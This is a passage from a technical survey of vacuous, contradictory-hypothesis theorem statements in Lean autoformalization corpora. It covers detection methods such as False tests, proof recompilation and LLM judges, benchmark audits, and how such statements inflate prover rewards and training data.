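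Assumptions after the colon cause another kind of miss. Xin and colleagues print the following statement and proof as an example of successful autoformalization.

```lean
example (a : ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ) (h₀ : ∀ x, f x = x ^ 3 - a * x - 1) :
    (∀ x, f x ≤ 0 → x ∈ Set.Iio (-1) ∪ Set.Ioi 1) → a = 3 := by
  intro h₁
  have h₂ := h₁ 0
  simp [h₀] at h₂
  have h₃ := h₁ 1
  simp [h₀] at h₃
  have h₄ := h₁ (-1)
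  simp [h₀] at h₄
  linarith
```

The assumption to the right of the colon is that f(x) ≤ 0 only if x is less than −1 or greater than 1. This is impossible because f(0) is −1 for every a, and 0 is in neither range. The proof would therefore work just as well for a = 4. The assumption also requires f(1) = −a and f(−1) = a − 2 to be positive, so a would have to be both negative and greater than 2. The informal problem contains the same impossible condition, so the translation is faithful even though the formal statement is vacuous.

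Xin and colleagues use the example to show that the model correctly translated "less than −1 or greater than 1". The statement may have passed their False test because the impossible assumption is to the right of the colon, where the test may have deleted it. Searching for a proof of ¬P would not have helped either, because P is the whole implication, which is true. Recompilation would fail at the first tactic, `intro h₁`, because `VacQ` has no assumption to introduce. A checker that first moved the assumption to the left of the colon should catch the contradiction, because `linarith` looks for a contradiction among the hypotheses when the goal is not an equation or inequality.

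Some proofs of vacuous theorems do not use the contradiction at all.

```lean
theorem honest_proof (x : ℝ) (h₁ : x < 0) (h₂ : x > 0) : x < 1 :=
  lt_trans h₁ one_pos
```

This proof uses only `h₁` and the fact that 0 < 1. It does not compile with `VacQ`, and it contains no derivation of `False`. A search for a proof of ¬P would expose the contradiction, because `x ≥ 1` can be proved only from `h₁` and `h₂` together. A False test would also expose it.

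In training, a prover often finds several proofs of the same statement, and one goal-independent proof is enough to show that the statement is vacuous. If half of a vacuous statement's proofs were goal-independent, four independent proofs would all escape the check about 6% of the time. The real chance is probably higher because a single prover tends to write similar proofs. Still, it would make sense to check every accepted proof before choosing one for the training data. Goedel-Prover's pipeline kept one accepted proof at random, which might be one that splits the goal first and so could escape the check.

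### What the vacuity check flagged

Mei and Douglas ran their vacuity check on three outside datasets: Beyond Compilation (graduate-level problems), ProofNet (undergraduate problems), and RLM25 (statements from six research-level formalization projects). They had an expert review the statements it flagged.

| Dataset | Statements | Flagged | Already labeled incorrect | New defects | False alarms |
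|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond Compilation | 351 | 23 | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| ProofNet | 367 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| RLM25 | 621 | 12 | no labels | 4 | 8 |

More than half of the 39 flags were false alarms. This is weak evidence about goal-independent proofs, however, because the vacuity check also tests whether a trivial method such as `rfl` or `simp` can prove the statement. (`rfl` proves equations whose two sides are the same by definition.) This test can flag a correct theorem simply because it is easy. Mei and Douglas plan to reduce false alarms by separating contradictory assumptions from "legitimate definitional identities and routine proofs".

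The recompilation part needs a finished proof. Beyond Compilation and the original ProofNet contain no finished proofs, so all 27 flags on those datasets came from the trivial methods. The published counts for RLM25 do not separate the two parts of the check. At most four of its 12 flags can mark defective statements with contradictory hypotheses, and possibly none do.

In a test on their own library, Mei and Douglas gave 20 statements impossible hypotheses. Their language-model comparison with the source caught all 20, but the vacuity check flagged none, probably because the altered statements had no finished proofs to recompile. The test therefore does not measure how often recompilation would succeed on statements that a prover had solved.

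The vacuity check's clearest success is the Fresnel theorem, which every other method in the comparison accepted. But Mei and Douglas built the check after a review of that theorem's proof revealed the contradiction, so the theorem is not an independent test. A better test would run the check on a prover's proofs of a set of vacuous statements, solved in various ways, and count how many it flagged.

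### The cost of checking a finished proof

Mei and Douglas report costs for 1,539 statements. The vacuity check made no language model calls on these statements, while the numerical check cost $314 and translating the statements back into English for comparison cost about $100. They do not give a running time for the vacuity check because most of the recorded times only measured how long it took to reuse earlier results.

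Goedel-Prover's figures work out at about 10 processor-seconds to check one attempt, which allows a rough estimate of the computation needed in training. At that rate, recompiling one proof for each of the 800,000 statements the prover eventually solved would take about 2,200 processor-hours. A False test with 16 attempts on each of those statements would take about 36,000 processor-hours, and the prover would first have to generate 12.8 million candidate proofs.

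A False test that uses only fixed tactics, like ProofPatch's, may take less compute than recompilation, but it has to find the contradiction from scratch. Recompilation reuses what the prover has already found, such as the right value to substitute into a hypothesis about all numbers.

Needing a finished proof matters less in training than for a benchmark, because a vacuous statement earns a reward only once the prover has proved it, and the checker can then recompile that proof. The False test is still useful before the search because it can keep the prover from wasting attempts on vacuous statements. It can also catch contradictions that the eventual proof does not use.

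## Language models as judges of statements in Goedel-Prover and later systems

The False test and recompilation check only the Lean code, so they cannot detect whether a consistent theorem matches the problem it came from. Goedel-Prover and its successor use a language model as a judge, which compares each translation with its source and decides whether the translation stays in the corpus. Whether the judge also removes contradictory hypotheses depends on its instructions and on how visible the contradiction is.

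### The judge in Goedel-Prover

Lin and colleagues generated 16 translations of each informal problem, eight from each of their two translators. One translator was trained on Lean Workbook and the other on translations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each translation had to compile with `sorry` and pass a "Faithfulness and Completeness" test, in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, judged it four times as "Appropriate" or "Inappropriate". A translation passed if at least half of the judgments were "Appropriate". The team then randomly selected one of the remaining translations from each translator.

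| Share of translations | Lean Workbook translator | Claude-based translator |
|---|---|---|
| Compile | 76.7% | 88.5% |
| Pass the judge | 48.1% | 80.4% |
| Pass both | 45.7% | 76.4% |
| At least one of eight passes both | 82.3% | 95.8% |

The judge rejected about 40% of the compiled translations from the first translator and 14% of those from the second. Of the 928,000 problems, 760,000 have accepted translations from both translators, 123,000 have one from a single translator, and about 45,000 have none. The corpus therefore contains 1.64 million statements.

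The judge's prompt lists four criteria: the translation should represent the problem's essential components, preserve its mathematical accuracy, follow its structure, and include all its assumptions, conditions and goals. All four compare the translation with the source, and none covers whether the assumptions can hold together. No other step in the pipeline tests for contradictory hypotheses either. Computing time is unlikely to be the reason. Judging each of 16 translations four times for every problem takes about 59 million judgments, while a False test at the median speed of ProofPatch's tactics would check the final 1.64 million statements in about 150 hours on one process.

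The paper also contains two examples of how a translation can resemble its source and still be wrong. Lin and colleagues print two translations of each of two problems, call all four reasonable, and use them to show that a translation's style affects the prover's success. One problem is to show that a = 0 if f(x) = 2^|x| + 3x² + ax + 1 is an even function. The prover solved one version in 14 of 16 attempts and failed all 16 attempts at the other, which has this form (the names here are different):

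```lean
def Symmetric' (g : ℝ → ℝ) : Prop := ∀ t, g (-t) = g t

theorem late_binder (g : ℝ → ℝ)
    (formula : ∀ t, g t = 2 ^ (|t|) + 3 * t ^ 2 + a * t + 1)
    (symm : Symmetric' g) (a : ℝ) : a = 0 := by sorry
```

As in the printed version, the hypothesis with the formula uses `a` before `(a : ℝ)` introduces it. By default, Lean adds a hidden variable for an undeclared letter, a feature that Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise dataset authors to switch off. The `a` in the conclusion is then a different variable, which no hypothesis mentions. The theorem is therefore false for a = 1, so style is probably not the explanation.

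The other problem is to show that 0 < x < 1 if log₁₀ x is negative. The prover failed in all 16 attempts to prove a version that does not assume that x is positive. Mathlib gives a negative number the same logarithm as its absolute value, so x = −1/2 is a counterexample.

Both statements have satisfiable hypotheses, so a False test would keep them too. But in both, the text looks right and means something different in Lean, which is the same kind of error that produces most contradictions.

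Lin and colleagues had people inspect a sample of the corpus when they began work on Goedel-Prover-V2. Over 80% of the unsolved statements were mistranslations that the judge had accepted. If the sample came from the 700,000 to 800,000 statements that the first Goedel-Prover left unsolved, at least a third of the corpus is mistranslated. The figure is of little use for estimating how many statements are vacuous, because a prover that finds a contradiction in a statement's hypotheses solves the statement, which removes it from the unsolved group.

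### Separate judges for faithfulness and correctness

For Goedel-Prover-V2, Lin and colleagues trained a new translator by expert iteration. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the first 50,000 translations, along with its reasoning, and in later rounds the team trained only on translations that compiled and passed a judge. On 300 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, 228 of the new translator's outputs passed, compared with 161 for Kimina-Autoformalizer. A drawback of this method is that if the judge regularly misses some type of contradiction, the translator is trained on examples of it.

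The judge's prompt has the same four criteria as before and adds four worked examples. The hypotheses are satisfiable in all four, so the prompt has no example of a contradictory translation labeled "Inappropriate". One example gives that label to a correct translation. Its task is to find the line through the two points where the tangents from (4, 3) touch a circle. The translation correctly states that these points lie on 2x + 2y − 7 = 0, but it is labeled "Inappropriate" because the statement already contains the answer. Another example, about the second x-intercept of a parabola, also contains its answer but is labeled "Appropriate".

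The team also needed new problems of suitable difficulty. Their pipeline for producing them has four steps.

1. Qwen3-32B writes easier versions of problems that the prover failed to solve and harder versions of problems that it solved.
2. The translator formalizes each new problem twice. Qwen3-8B judges each translation three times, the majority decides, and at most one translation survives.
3. Qwen3-32B reads the surviving Lean statement without the informal problem and judges four times whether it is correct and whether it is too simple.
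4. The team removes duplicates.

Step 1 can create contradictions in the source itself, because the prompt for harder versions suggests changing the numbers in a problem. For example, the equation t² − 12t + 180 = 160 has solutions 2 and 10, but if the model changes 160 to 140, the new equation has no real solutions.

```lean
theorem variant (t : ℝ) (h : t ^ 2 - 12 * t + 180 = 140) : t = 2 := by
  exfalso
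  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (t - 6)]
```

The new equation is equivalent to (t − 6)² = −4, which no real number satisfies. The prompt requires new problems to be valid and solvable, but if the model writes an unsolvable one anyway, the translation is still faithful and the judge in step 2 is right to accept it.

Step 3 could catch the error because its judge has to evaluate the formal statement itself, but its questions are not well suited to this. A vacuous theorem is true, so the right answer to "is it correct?" is yes. If the judge detects the contradiction and answers no, the pipeline may discard the statement, but it also adds the negations of incorrect statements to the data. If it negates the whole theorem, the result is false, and any attempts to prove it are wasted.

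The question about simplicity gives the judge another chance to catch an obvious contradiction, since a theorem that contains one is easy to prove. But the pipeline drops a statement as too simple only if all four judgments agree. The prompt also exempts problems about integers, complex numbers, matrices or functional equations from this label. Many of the contradictions described earlier are therefore exempt, including DeepSeek-Prover's three equations about every complex number, which a one-line Lean proof refutes.

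As in the first Goedel-Prover, no step in the statement pipeline searches for a proof of `False` from the hypotheses or for a witness.

### How much repeated votes help

Repeating a judgment reduces random error. Let p be the probability that one judgment of a particular bad translation is "Appropriate". The first Goedel-Prover keeps this translation if at least two of four judgments are, which happens with probability

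$$1-(1-p)^4-4p(1-p)^3.$$

If each judgment independently accepts a faulty statement with probability $p$, the majority of three in Goedel-Prover-V2 accepts it with probability $3p^2(1-p)+p^3$. If the translator makes the same mistake every time, each new translation gives that mistake another chance to get past the judge.

| p | Passes 2 of 4 votes | At least one of 8 such translations passes | Passes 2 of 3 votes | At least one of 2 such translations passes |
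|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 35% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 35% | 97% | 22% | 39% |
| 50% | 69% | almost 100% | 50% | 75% |

Even when a single judgment is right 90% of the time, a persistent mistranslation has about a one-in-three chance of entering the first corpus. Goedel-Prover-V2's rule is stricter, mainly because it allows only two translations. But repeated votes from one model cannot correct an error that the model makes consistently. If the judge rarely notices a contradiction, p is close to 1, and both rules almost always keep the statement.

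### Grades for quality in DeepSeek-Prover

Xin and colleagues graded DeepSeek-Prover's translations for another reason: many were too simple. They gave the model scoring criteria and sample problems from miniF2F, and had it reason step by step before choosing "excellent", "good", "above average", "fair" or "poor". A manual review confirmed that the grades were close to human intuition, and the team dropped the statements graded "fair" or "poor".

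They handled contradictory hypotheses separately, with the False test. This makes sense because a vacuous statement can look hard. A reader who misses the contradiction in the statement about θ sees complex numbers, a tangent and an exact angle, and could easily give the content a good grade.

| System | Judge | What it assesses | Rule for keeping a statement | Test for contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
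| DeepSeek-Prover | DeepSeek-Prover itself | content and quality | one of the top three grades | False test |
| Goedel-Prover | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | faithfulness | at least 2 of 4 votes | none |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, new problems | Qwen3-8B, then Qwen3-32B | faithfulness, then correctness and difficulty | at least 2 of 3 votes, then the filter in step 3 | none |

### How a judge could notice a contradiction

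A judge can catch a contradictory statement indirectly by comparing it with its source. The FormalMATH problem about sums over divisors specifies positive integers, but its translation covers every natural number. A careful judge can reject the translation for that difference without working out that the hypothesis fails at 0.

This does not help when the source and the translation match clause by clause. In the problem about periodic words, "N is the minimal period" becomes "no number below N is a period", which is how a mathematician would explain the phrase. In the exercise about half of n, the formula `1 / 2 * n = 3` copies the source exactly. To catch the errors, the judge would have to take into account that Mathlib counts 0 as a period and that Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0.

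Comparing a formal statement with its source gives the wrong result for a training corpus if the source problem is impossible. The version of the Fermat Contest problem that requires all three coefficients to be positive has no solutions, and neither does a faithful translation of it. Because the translation is faithful, "Appropriate" is still the correct answer to the question in Goedel-Prover's prompt.

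A judge can also check whether the hypotheses can all hold at once, without consulting the source. For the three equations about complex numbers, it only has to try z = 1. For the Fresnel zeros, each of the four hypotheses looks plausible alone. To find the contradiction, the judge must combine them with the mirror symmetry, which the statement does not mention. This is the same work a prover does, but Lean does not check the judge's reasoning.

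The design of some methods makes this kind of reasoning less likely. LeanScorer, part of the Mathesis project by Xuejun and colleagues (2025), splits a statement into components and has a language model judge each one separately. The judge therefore cannot detect a contradiction between components that are individually correct. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* has a similar gap in its four criteria for meaning and inference, which cover symbols, individual statements, the completeness of the translation, and whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Contradictory premises automatically meet the last criterion because everything follows from them.

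### Measured error rates

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on 92 problems with known labels, taken from FormalMATH, ProofNet, ProverBench and CombiBench. The models checked each problem separately for six kinds of error, making 552 classifications per model. The prompts described the error and gave examples. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of errors found) and have a maximum of 1.

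| Kind of error | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition mismatch | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Specification error, such as a missing condition | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Quantifier or index | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Wrong domain | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Error in the informal problem | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Formalization error | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Both models did badly on the last class, which includes contradictory hypotheses. The class also includes mistranslated goals and missing parts of a problem, so 0.18 is not a detection rate for contradictions.

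The low scores come mostly from false alarms. Over all six classes, GPT-5.2 had a recall of 0.91, a precision of 0.24 and an accuracy of 54.6%. These figures imply that the correct answer was "yes" for about 84 of the 552 questions, while GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to about 320. Some of the false alarms may be real errors that the model put in the wrong class. A filter for training data does not need to identify the class of an error, so GPT-5.2 might work better as a filter than these scores suggest.

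Mei and Douglas measured the accepted-error rate, the share of accepted statements that are labeled incorrect, which is closer to what a filter does. They used 471 statements from their library of special functions, 351 from Beyond Compilation and 367 from ProofNet. Each cell below gives the accepted-error rate, followed by the share of correct statements that the method wrongly flagged.

| Method | Special functions | Beyond Compilation | ProofNet |
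|---|---|---|---|
| Combined method | 4.8% / 45.1% | 1.9% / 38.4% | 9.2% / 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 15.7% / 17.6% | 4.4% / 11.4% | 14.8% / 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 31.0% / 12.1% | 9.2% / 3.3% | 21.4% / 0.6% |
| LeanScorer, using GPT-5.5 | 10.8% / 54.4% | 4.0% / 31.4% | 12.6% / 27.6% |
| FormalAlign | 42.1% / 75.8% | 35.3% / 63.3% | 80.0% / 97.5% |

FormalAlign is a model trained specifically to score how well a formal statement matches an informal one. At the threshold used in this test, it did much worse than the general-purpose models.

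The combined method flags a statement if any of four checks does. GPT-5.5 first judges the statement directly. For the back-translation check, Gemini 3.1 Pro translates the Lean statement into English without seeing its comments, and GPT-5.5 compares the English with the source. The other two checks are numerical and vacuity checks. The language models account for most of the gain on Beyond Compilation. GPT-5.5 as a direct judge missed 10 of the 106 incorrect statements. Adding back-translation reduced this to 5, and adding the other two checks reduced it only to 3 or 4 (the paper's tables differ).

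The combined method appears to flag many correct statements, but some of the labels are wrong. An expert who reviewed the flags on Beyond Compilation found defects in the translation or the source for 61 statements labeled "correct", and judged 35 flags to be false alarms. If those 61 statements no longer count as correct, the false alarm rate falls from 38% to about 19%.

The accepted-error rate also depends on how many of the judged statements are incorrect. More than 60% of the special-function statements were incorrect because the set includes deliberate errors and old mistakes. The share of incorrect statements that a judge misses is easier to apply to another corpus. GPT-5.5 missed between 9% and 13% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed between 22% and 25%. Judging 16 statements in one request reduces the number of calls, but it raised the share that GPT-5.5 missed on the special functions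 from 10% to 16%.

These rates cover errors of every kind, and there is much less direct evidence on contradictions. All the judges and baselines accepted the vacuous Fresnel theorem, although just comparing it with the source could have revealed that it orders the zeros differently. One theorem is not enough to estimate a detection rate.

### Using a judge together with the False test

A pipeline should not replace its judge with a False test, because the test misses true theorems that leave out part of the original problem. Lin and colleagues found an example in miniF2F, based on a problem from the 1981 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem defines a function f by three equations and asks for the value of f(4, 1981). The Lean version states only an intermediate step, a formula that relates f(4, y + 1) to f(4, y). A function that satisfies the three equations exists, and the Lean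 theorem is true, so neither a False test nor a search for counterexamples would reject it. A judge that reads the original problem can detect that the final answer is missing.

A result in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* helps to compare the two kinds of check. It concerns a system that revises a translation until it passes every check. Let w be the share of problems for which the system returns a wrong translation, and c the share for which it returns a correct one. Now add a check that rejects a fraction f of those correct translations and misses a fraction m of the wrong ones. If the sequence of candidate translations stays the same, the new share w′ of wrong results satisfies

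$$m\,w \;\le\; w' \;\le\; w + c\,f.$$

The upper bound allows for harm because a system that rejects a correct translation moves on to later candidates and may accept a wrong one.

If the source assumes that its objects exist, a correct translation has satisfiable hypotheses, so a False test never rejects it and f is 0. Adding the test therefore cannot increase the share of wrong results, but m is large because the test misses most wrong translations. ProofPatch, which also looks for counterexamples, flagged only 5 to 8% of unfaithful statements. At that rate, the test would remove at most 8% of the wrong results.

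Mei and Douglas's figures give an m of about 0.1 and an f between 0.08 and 0.18 for GPT-5.5 as a single judge. Adding the judge could remove up to about 90% of the wrong results, but it could also do harm. These rates come from fixed datasets, so they are only a rough guide to how the judge would perform in a system that revises its translations.

A pipeline can also make a judge's opinion about the hypotheses checkable by requiring a witness, that is, specific values that satisfy them. A judge that reads `1 / 2 * n = 3` as ordinary mathematics will propose n = 6, which Lean can then test.

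```lean
example : 1 / 2 * (6 : ℕ) = 3 := by
  norm_num  -- fails, because the left side is 0
```

The failure shows that the judge and Lean interpret the formula differently. It does not prove that the hypothesis is contradictory, because another value might work, but the pipeline can then send the statement to a False test.

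## How many vacuous statements the corpora contain

The papers on DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover do not report how many of their training statements are vacuous. The error rates they give cover all kinds of mistranslation. The most detailed audits are of benchmarks, which are much smaller than training corpora and have usually had some human review.

### Training corpora

Xin and colleagues did not publish a count of vacuous statements, although DeepSeek-Prover's pipeline ran the False test on its statements. They started with 869,659 informal problems and kept 712,073 formal statements. The difference of 157,586, or 18%, may not be the number of statements the filters removed, because the model may have translated some problems more than once. The paper does not give the number of statements before filtering. Even if it did, the number removed would include statements rejected for their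 quality grades as well as those rejected for contradictory hypotheses.

The size of the final training set is also hard to interpret. Xin and colleagues refer to 8 million formal statements with proofs, about eleven times the number of statements that passed the filters. The total presumably includes multiple proofs of some statements, as well as proofs of negations. A vacuous statement with many short proofs could therefore make up a larger share of the training data than of the distinct statements.

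They estimate that at least 20% of the filtered statements, or at least 142,000, were incorrect. They use this figure to explain why the prover wasted so much time on statements it could not prove, so they probably mean false statements. The figure may also include some vacuous statements, because the prover can prove the opposite conclusion too when the hypotheses are contradictory.

Goedel-Prover's pipeline had no test for contradictions, so it produced no count of them. *Ax-Prover* describes one problem in the Numina collection as contradictory, but the problem appears to be false rather than contradictory.

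*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) reports how often two small provers, working on statements from three translators, showed that a translation was unfaithful.

| Translator | Statements flagged as unfaithful |
|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B | 6.5% |
| StepFun-Formalizer-7B | 5.2% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 4.5% |
| All three | 5.4% |

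The rate also varied by source. It was 4.7% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, about 12% on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations, and 5.2% on the 2026 examination.

These are not vacuity rates, because a wrong answer can be provable from consistent hypotheses as well as from contradictory ones, which make every candidate answer provable. In the mistranslated problem about the smallest n with 1/2 < n/9, for example, Lean rounds both fractions down to whole numbers, so the provable answer is 9 instead of 5.

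### The audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total. Most of the 4,833 findings are warnings, including 1,518 about possible division by zero. They class 398 findings as mechanically certified (399 in one passage). Of these, 199 concern axioms and 79 are counterexamples.

The published table has no column for vacuous theorems. Subtracting the axioms and counterexamples leaves 120 certified findings, distributed as follows.

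| Benchmark | Problems | Certified findings | Axioms | Counterexamples | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH | 5,560 | 141 | 0 | 55 | 86 |
| FormalMATH, "lite" subset | 425 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 208 | 199 | 5 | 4 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| ProofNet, corrected version | 371 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | 3,166 | 36 | 0 | 11 | 25 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

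The remainder can differ from the number of vacuous statements because the table omits several small categories and one statement can trigger more than one checker. If each certified finding belongs to only one category, VacuousCheck found at most 120 vacuous statements, including at most 86 in FormalMATH (1.5% of that benchmark).

Dividing 120 by 10,318 would not give a meaningful rate, because many problems are counted more than once. The seven versions of miniF2F contain largely the same 488 problems, and two of them differ only in how they split the problems into training and test sets. The "lite" version of FormalMATH is a subset of the full benchmark. Counting each benchmark once leaves about 6,844 problems, but the findings cannot be deduplicated in the same way, because each version has its own corrections. For example, an early version of one miniF2F port had 13 certified findings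 and a later version had 6.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models as judges on 92 problems, but this set cannot be used to estimate a rate either, because some of the problems came from community error reports and from corrections to the benchmarks.

### How much the counts miss

VacuousCheck's count is a lower bound, because its two tactics probably miss contradictions such as the one in FormalMATH's problem about sums over divisors.

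Audits of ProofNet suggest how far the number of certified errors can fall below the number found by a thorough review. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checkers certified five errors in the original version, all by counterexample. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) describes a more thorough review, which found mistakes in 118 of 371 entries. The reviewers read every statement and examined proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 for signs that the prover had exploited an error. They also searched for counterexamples, and for contradictory hypotheses with a method similar to hypothesis rejection. They went through this procedure three times. The total of 118 includes all these kinds of mistakes, not only contradictory hypotheses.

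*Ground False*, a 2026 audit, found even more defects. Of 367 ProofNet formalizations, 104 were false and another 100 were unfaithful but not false, so 56% were defective. If the versions are comparable, the automatic checkers had found only about 5% of the false statements. Their detection rate for vacuous statements could be higher or lower, since finding a contradiction is a different task from finding a counterexample.

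The *Ground False* figures also give an upper bound. A vacuous statement is true, so it cannot be one of the 104 false ones. A vacuous translation is also unfaithful, unless the original exercise is itself contradictory. If the audit found every unfaithful translation, at most 100 of the 367, or 27%, can be vacuous because of a translation error. The actual number is probably much lower, because those 100 include true statements that leave out part of an exercise.

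Che and colleagues, and Mei and Douglas, found at most a handful of contradictions in the outside datasets they checked, but neither team ran a strong neural prover on the False test.

Even statements written by people turn out to contain more errors as more people read them. *FormalConjectures*, a repository of formalized conjectures, contains 3,604 statements. According to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), the maintainers of *FormalConjectures* had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations by October 2, 2026. The share of statements that were wrong may differ from 14% (511 of 3,604), because one statement can need several fixes and other errors may still be undiscovered.

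Provers' released proofs could give a direct lower bound on the number of vacuous statements in benchmarks. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu checked 635 proofs of miniF2F problems, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. None contained `sorry` or relied on axioms outside the permitted set. Yang and colleagues treat vacuity as a separate reason to distrust pass rates. Their result cannot rule it out, because a proof from contradictory hypotheses needs no extra axioms.

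Recompiling those 635 proofs with an arbitrary conclusion would reveal some of the vacuous statements among them. The same check is not possible for Goedel-Prover-V2's results on miniF2F, because Yang and colleagues found that its "released proofs" are only the benchmark statements with `sorry` in place of a proof.

### Why a benchmark rate does not carry over

Even a complete count for a benchmark would not show how many vacuous statements a training corpus contains. *Ground False* reports that the same audit procedure found 4.8% to 60.0% of statements unfaithful across six other benchmarks, and attributes the variation mainly to how people curated each benchmark. A corpus of a million machine translations has had no comparable human review.

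Of the audited benchmarks, FormalMATH most resembles a training corpus, because language models translated its problems. But experts then reviewed the translations, so its vacuity rate should be lower than that of similar unreviewed data. Differences in subject could instead make a benchmark's rate higher than a corpus's, because DeepSeek-Prover's competition problems may give a translator fewer chances to misuse an unfamiliar definition than ProofNet's textbook exercises do.

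The filters matter too, so even DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover could have ended up with different rates from the same translations.

Contradictory premises also arise in another field, the translation of logic puzzles from English into formal logic. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system that does this translation and uses a prover to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. One component, the repair prover, changed the answer in 378 cases. A check with the automatic solver Z3 showed that 69 of these changes (18%) relied on contradictory formal premises.

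In 56 of the 69 cases, the translated premises were contradictory before the system derived anything from them. All 56 came from ProverQA, one of three puzzle collections. In 17 of them, the translator had read "either ... or" as allowing both options, whereas ProverQA uses the phrase to mean exactly one.

The 18% covers only cases where the repair prover changed an answer, and contradictory premises make it easy to find a proof that justifies a change. It is therefore not an estimate for all the puzzles, let alone for mathematical corpora.

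### A measurement that would settle the question

A prover can help estimate, without human labels, how often translations are unfaithful. *FaithformBench* alters mostly valid reasoning steps so that most become invalid. If the prover then proves the translation of an altered step, the translation is probably unfaithful. A translation can fail this way because it is vacuous or because its conclusion is trivial, so measuring vacuity requires running the False test and searching for witnesses on a random sample of the corpus.

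1. Draw statements at random from the final corpus, including both solved and unsolved ones. Record the informal source of each.
2. Run the False test on each statement, with a strong current prover and many attempts.
3. For the remaining statements, search for a witness that Lean can confirm and that is one of the cases the source intends.
4. Have experts examine the statements for which neither search succeeded, as well as the contradictory ones, some of which may be legitimate theorems of non-existence.
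5. Report the contradictory, satisfiable and unresolved statements separately.

Suppose that in a sample of 2,000 statements, 40 have proven contradictions that are real defects, 1,860 have suitable witnesses, and 100 remain unresolved. Between 2% and 7% of the sample is then vacuous. If experts find witnesses for all 100, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 2.7% for the whole corpus. A larger sample would narrow this interval but would not settle the unresolved statements.

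The computation is feasible. At Goedel-Prover's rate of about 10 processor-seconds per check, 1,000 attempts at each of 2,000 statements would take about 5,600 processor-hours, or 7% of the checking in one of its training rounds. If a single attempt has a 0.1% chance of finding a contradiction, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of finding one.

Running two different provers would give some indication of how many contradictions both had missed. The results for two provers in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* illustrate the method, although they cover unfaithful translations in general. The larger prover flagged 4.8% of statements and the smaller one 3.6%. Together they flagged 5.4%, so their overlap must be about 3.0%. The larger prover therefore caught about 83% of the errors that the smaller one found. If it caught the same share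 of all errors, about 5.8% of statements would be unfaithful. That estimate is probably too low, because related models tend to miss the same errors.

Expert review in step 4 would need a Lean-checked witness wherever possible, because experts overlook errors too. People formalized and reviewed the 50 theorem statements in the Annals dataset by hand, but later audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found mistakes in the formalizations of 11 papers and missing assumptions in the original text of 7 others. Similar audits could help experts with the unresolved statements, but only a proof of `False` or a witness would settle whether the hypotheses contradict each other.

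## How vacuous statements inflate rewards and what provers learn from them

Nobody has published the share of vacuous statements in a large training corpus, so the calculations below use assumed numbers. They show that vacuous statements can be too rare to noticeably change a pass rate and still supply a large part of the proofs that a prover trains on.

### From a share of statements to a share of proofs

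Let v be the share of vacuous statements in a corpus, $p_v$ the pass rate on them, and $p_f$ the pass rate on all the other statements. The measured pass rate is then $v\,p_v + (1-v)\,p_f$. Without the vacuous statements it would be $p_f$, so the reward inflation is

$$v\,p_v + (1-v)\,p_f - p_f = v\,(p_v - p_f).$$

The vacuous share of the accepted proofs is

$$\frac{v\,p_v}{v\,p_v + (1-v)\,p_f}.$$

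Suppose that 3% of the statements are vacuous and that the prover succeeds in 90% of its attempts at them.

| Pass rate on other statements | Measured pass rate | Inflation | Vacuous share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31.8% | 1.8 points | 8.5% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 2.4 points | 22% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 2.6 points | 36% |
| 1% | 3.7% | 2.7 points | 74% |

The inflation cannot exceed v, so here it stays below 3 points and could be mistaken for ordinary progress. The last column matters more for training, because expert iteration adds the accepted proofs to the training data. Accepted proofs from harder corpora are more contaminated because the prover still finds contradictions but proves fewer of the other statements.

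The result depends heavily on how easy the contradictions are to find. If the prover succeeds in 20% of its attempts at vacuous statements and 30% at the others, the inflation is −0.3 points, and vacuous statements supply 2% of the accepted proofs, less than their share of the corpus. A False test first removes the statements whose contradictions are easiest to find, so it lowers both v and $p_v$.

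For Goedel-Prover, Lin and colleagues collected proofs of more than 800,000 of their 1.78 million statements, an overall success rate of about 45%. If 3% of the statements were vacuous and the prover had solved 90% of those, they would account for about 48,000 of the proofs, or 6%.

The share of vacuous proofs in the training data also depends on how many proofs of each statement a pipeline keeps. Suppose the prover makes 16 attempts at every statement, and each attempt succeeds 90% of the time on vacuous statements and 10% of the time on the others. If the pipeline keeps every accepted proof, 22% of them are vacuous, as in the table. If it keeps one proof per solved statement, as Goedel-Prover's does, the share falls to 3.7%, because the prover also solves 81% of the other statements at least once. Keeping one proof helps less on real corpora, where a prover solves some statements nearly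 every time and others never. At the extreme, if it always solved a tenth of the other statements and never solved the rest, keeping one proof per statement would not help at all.

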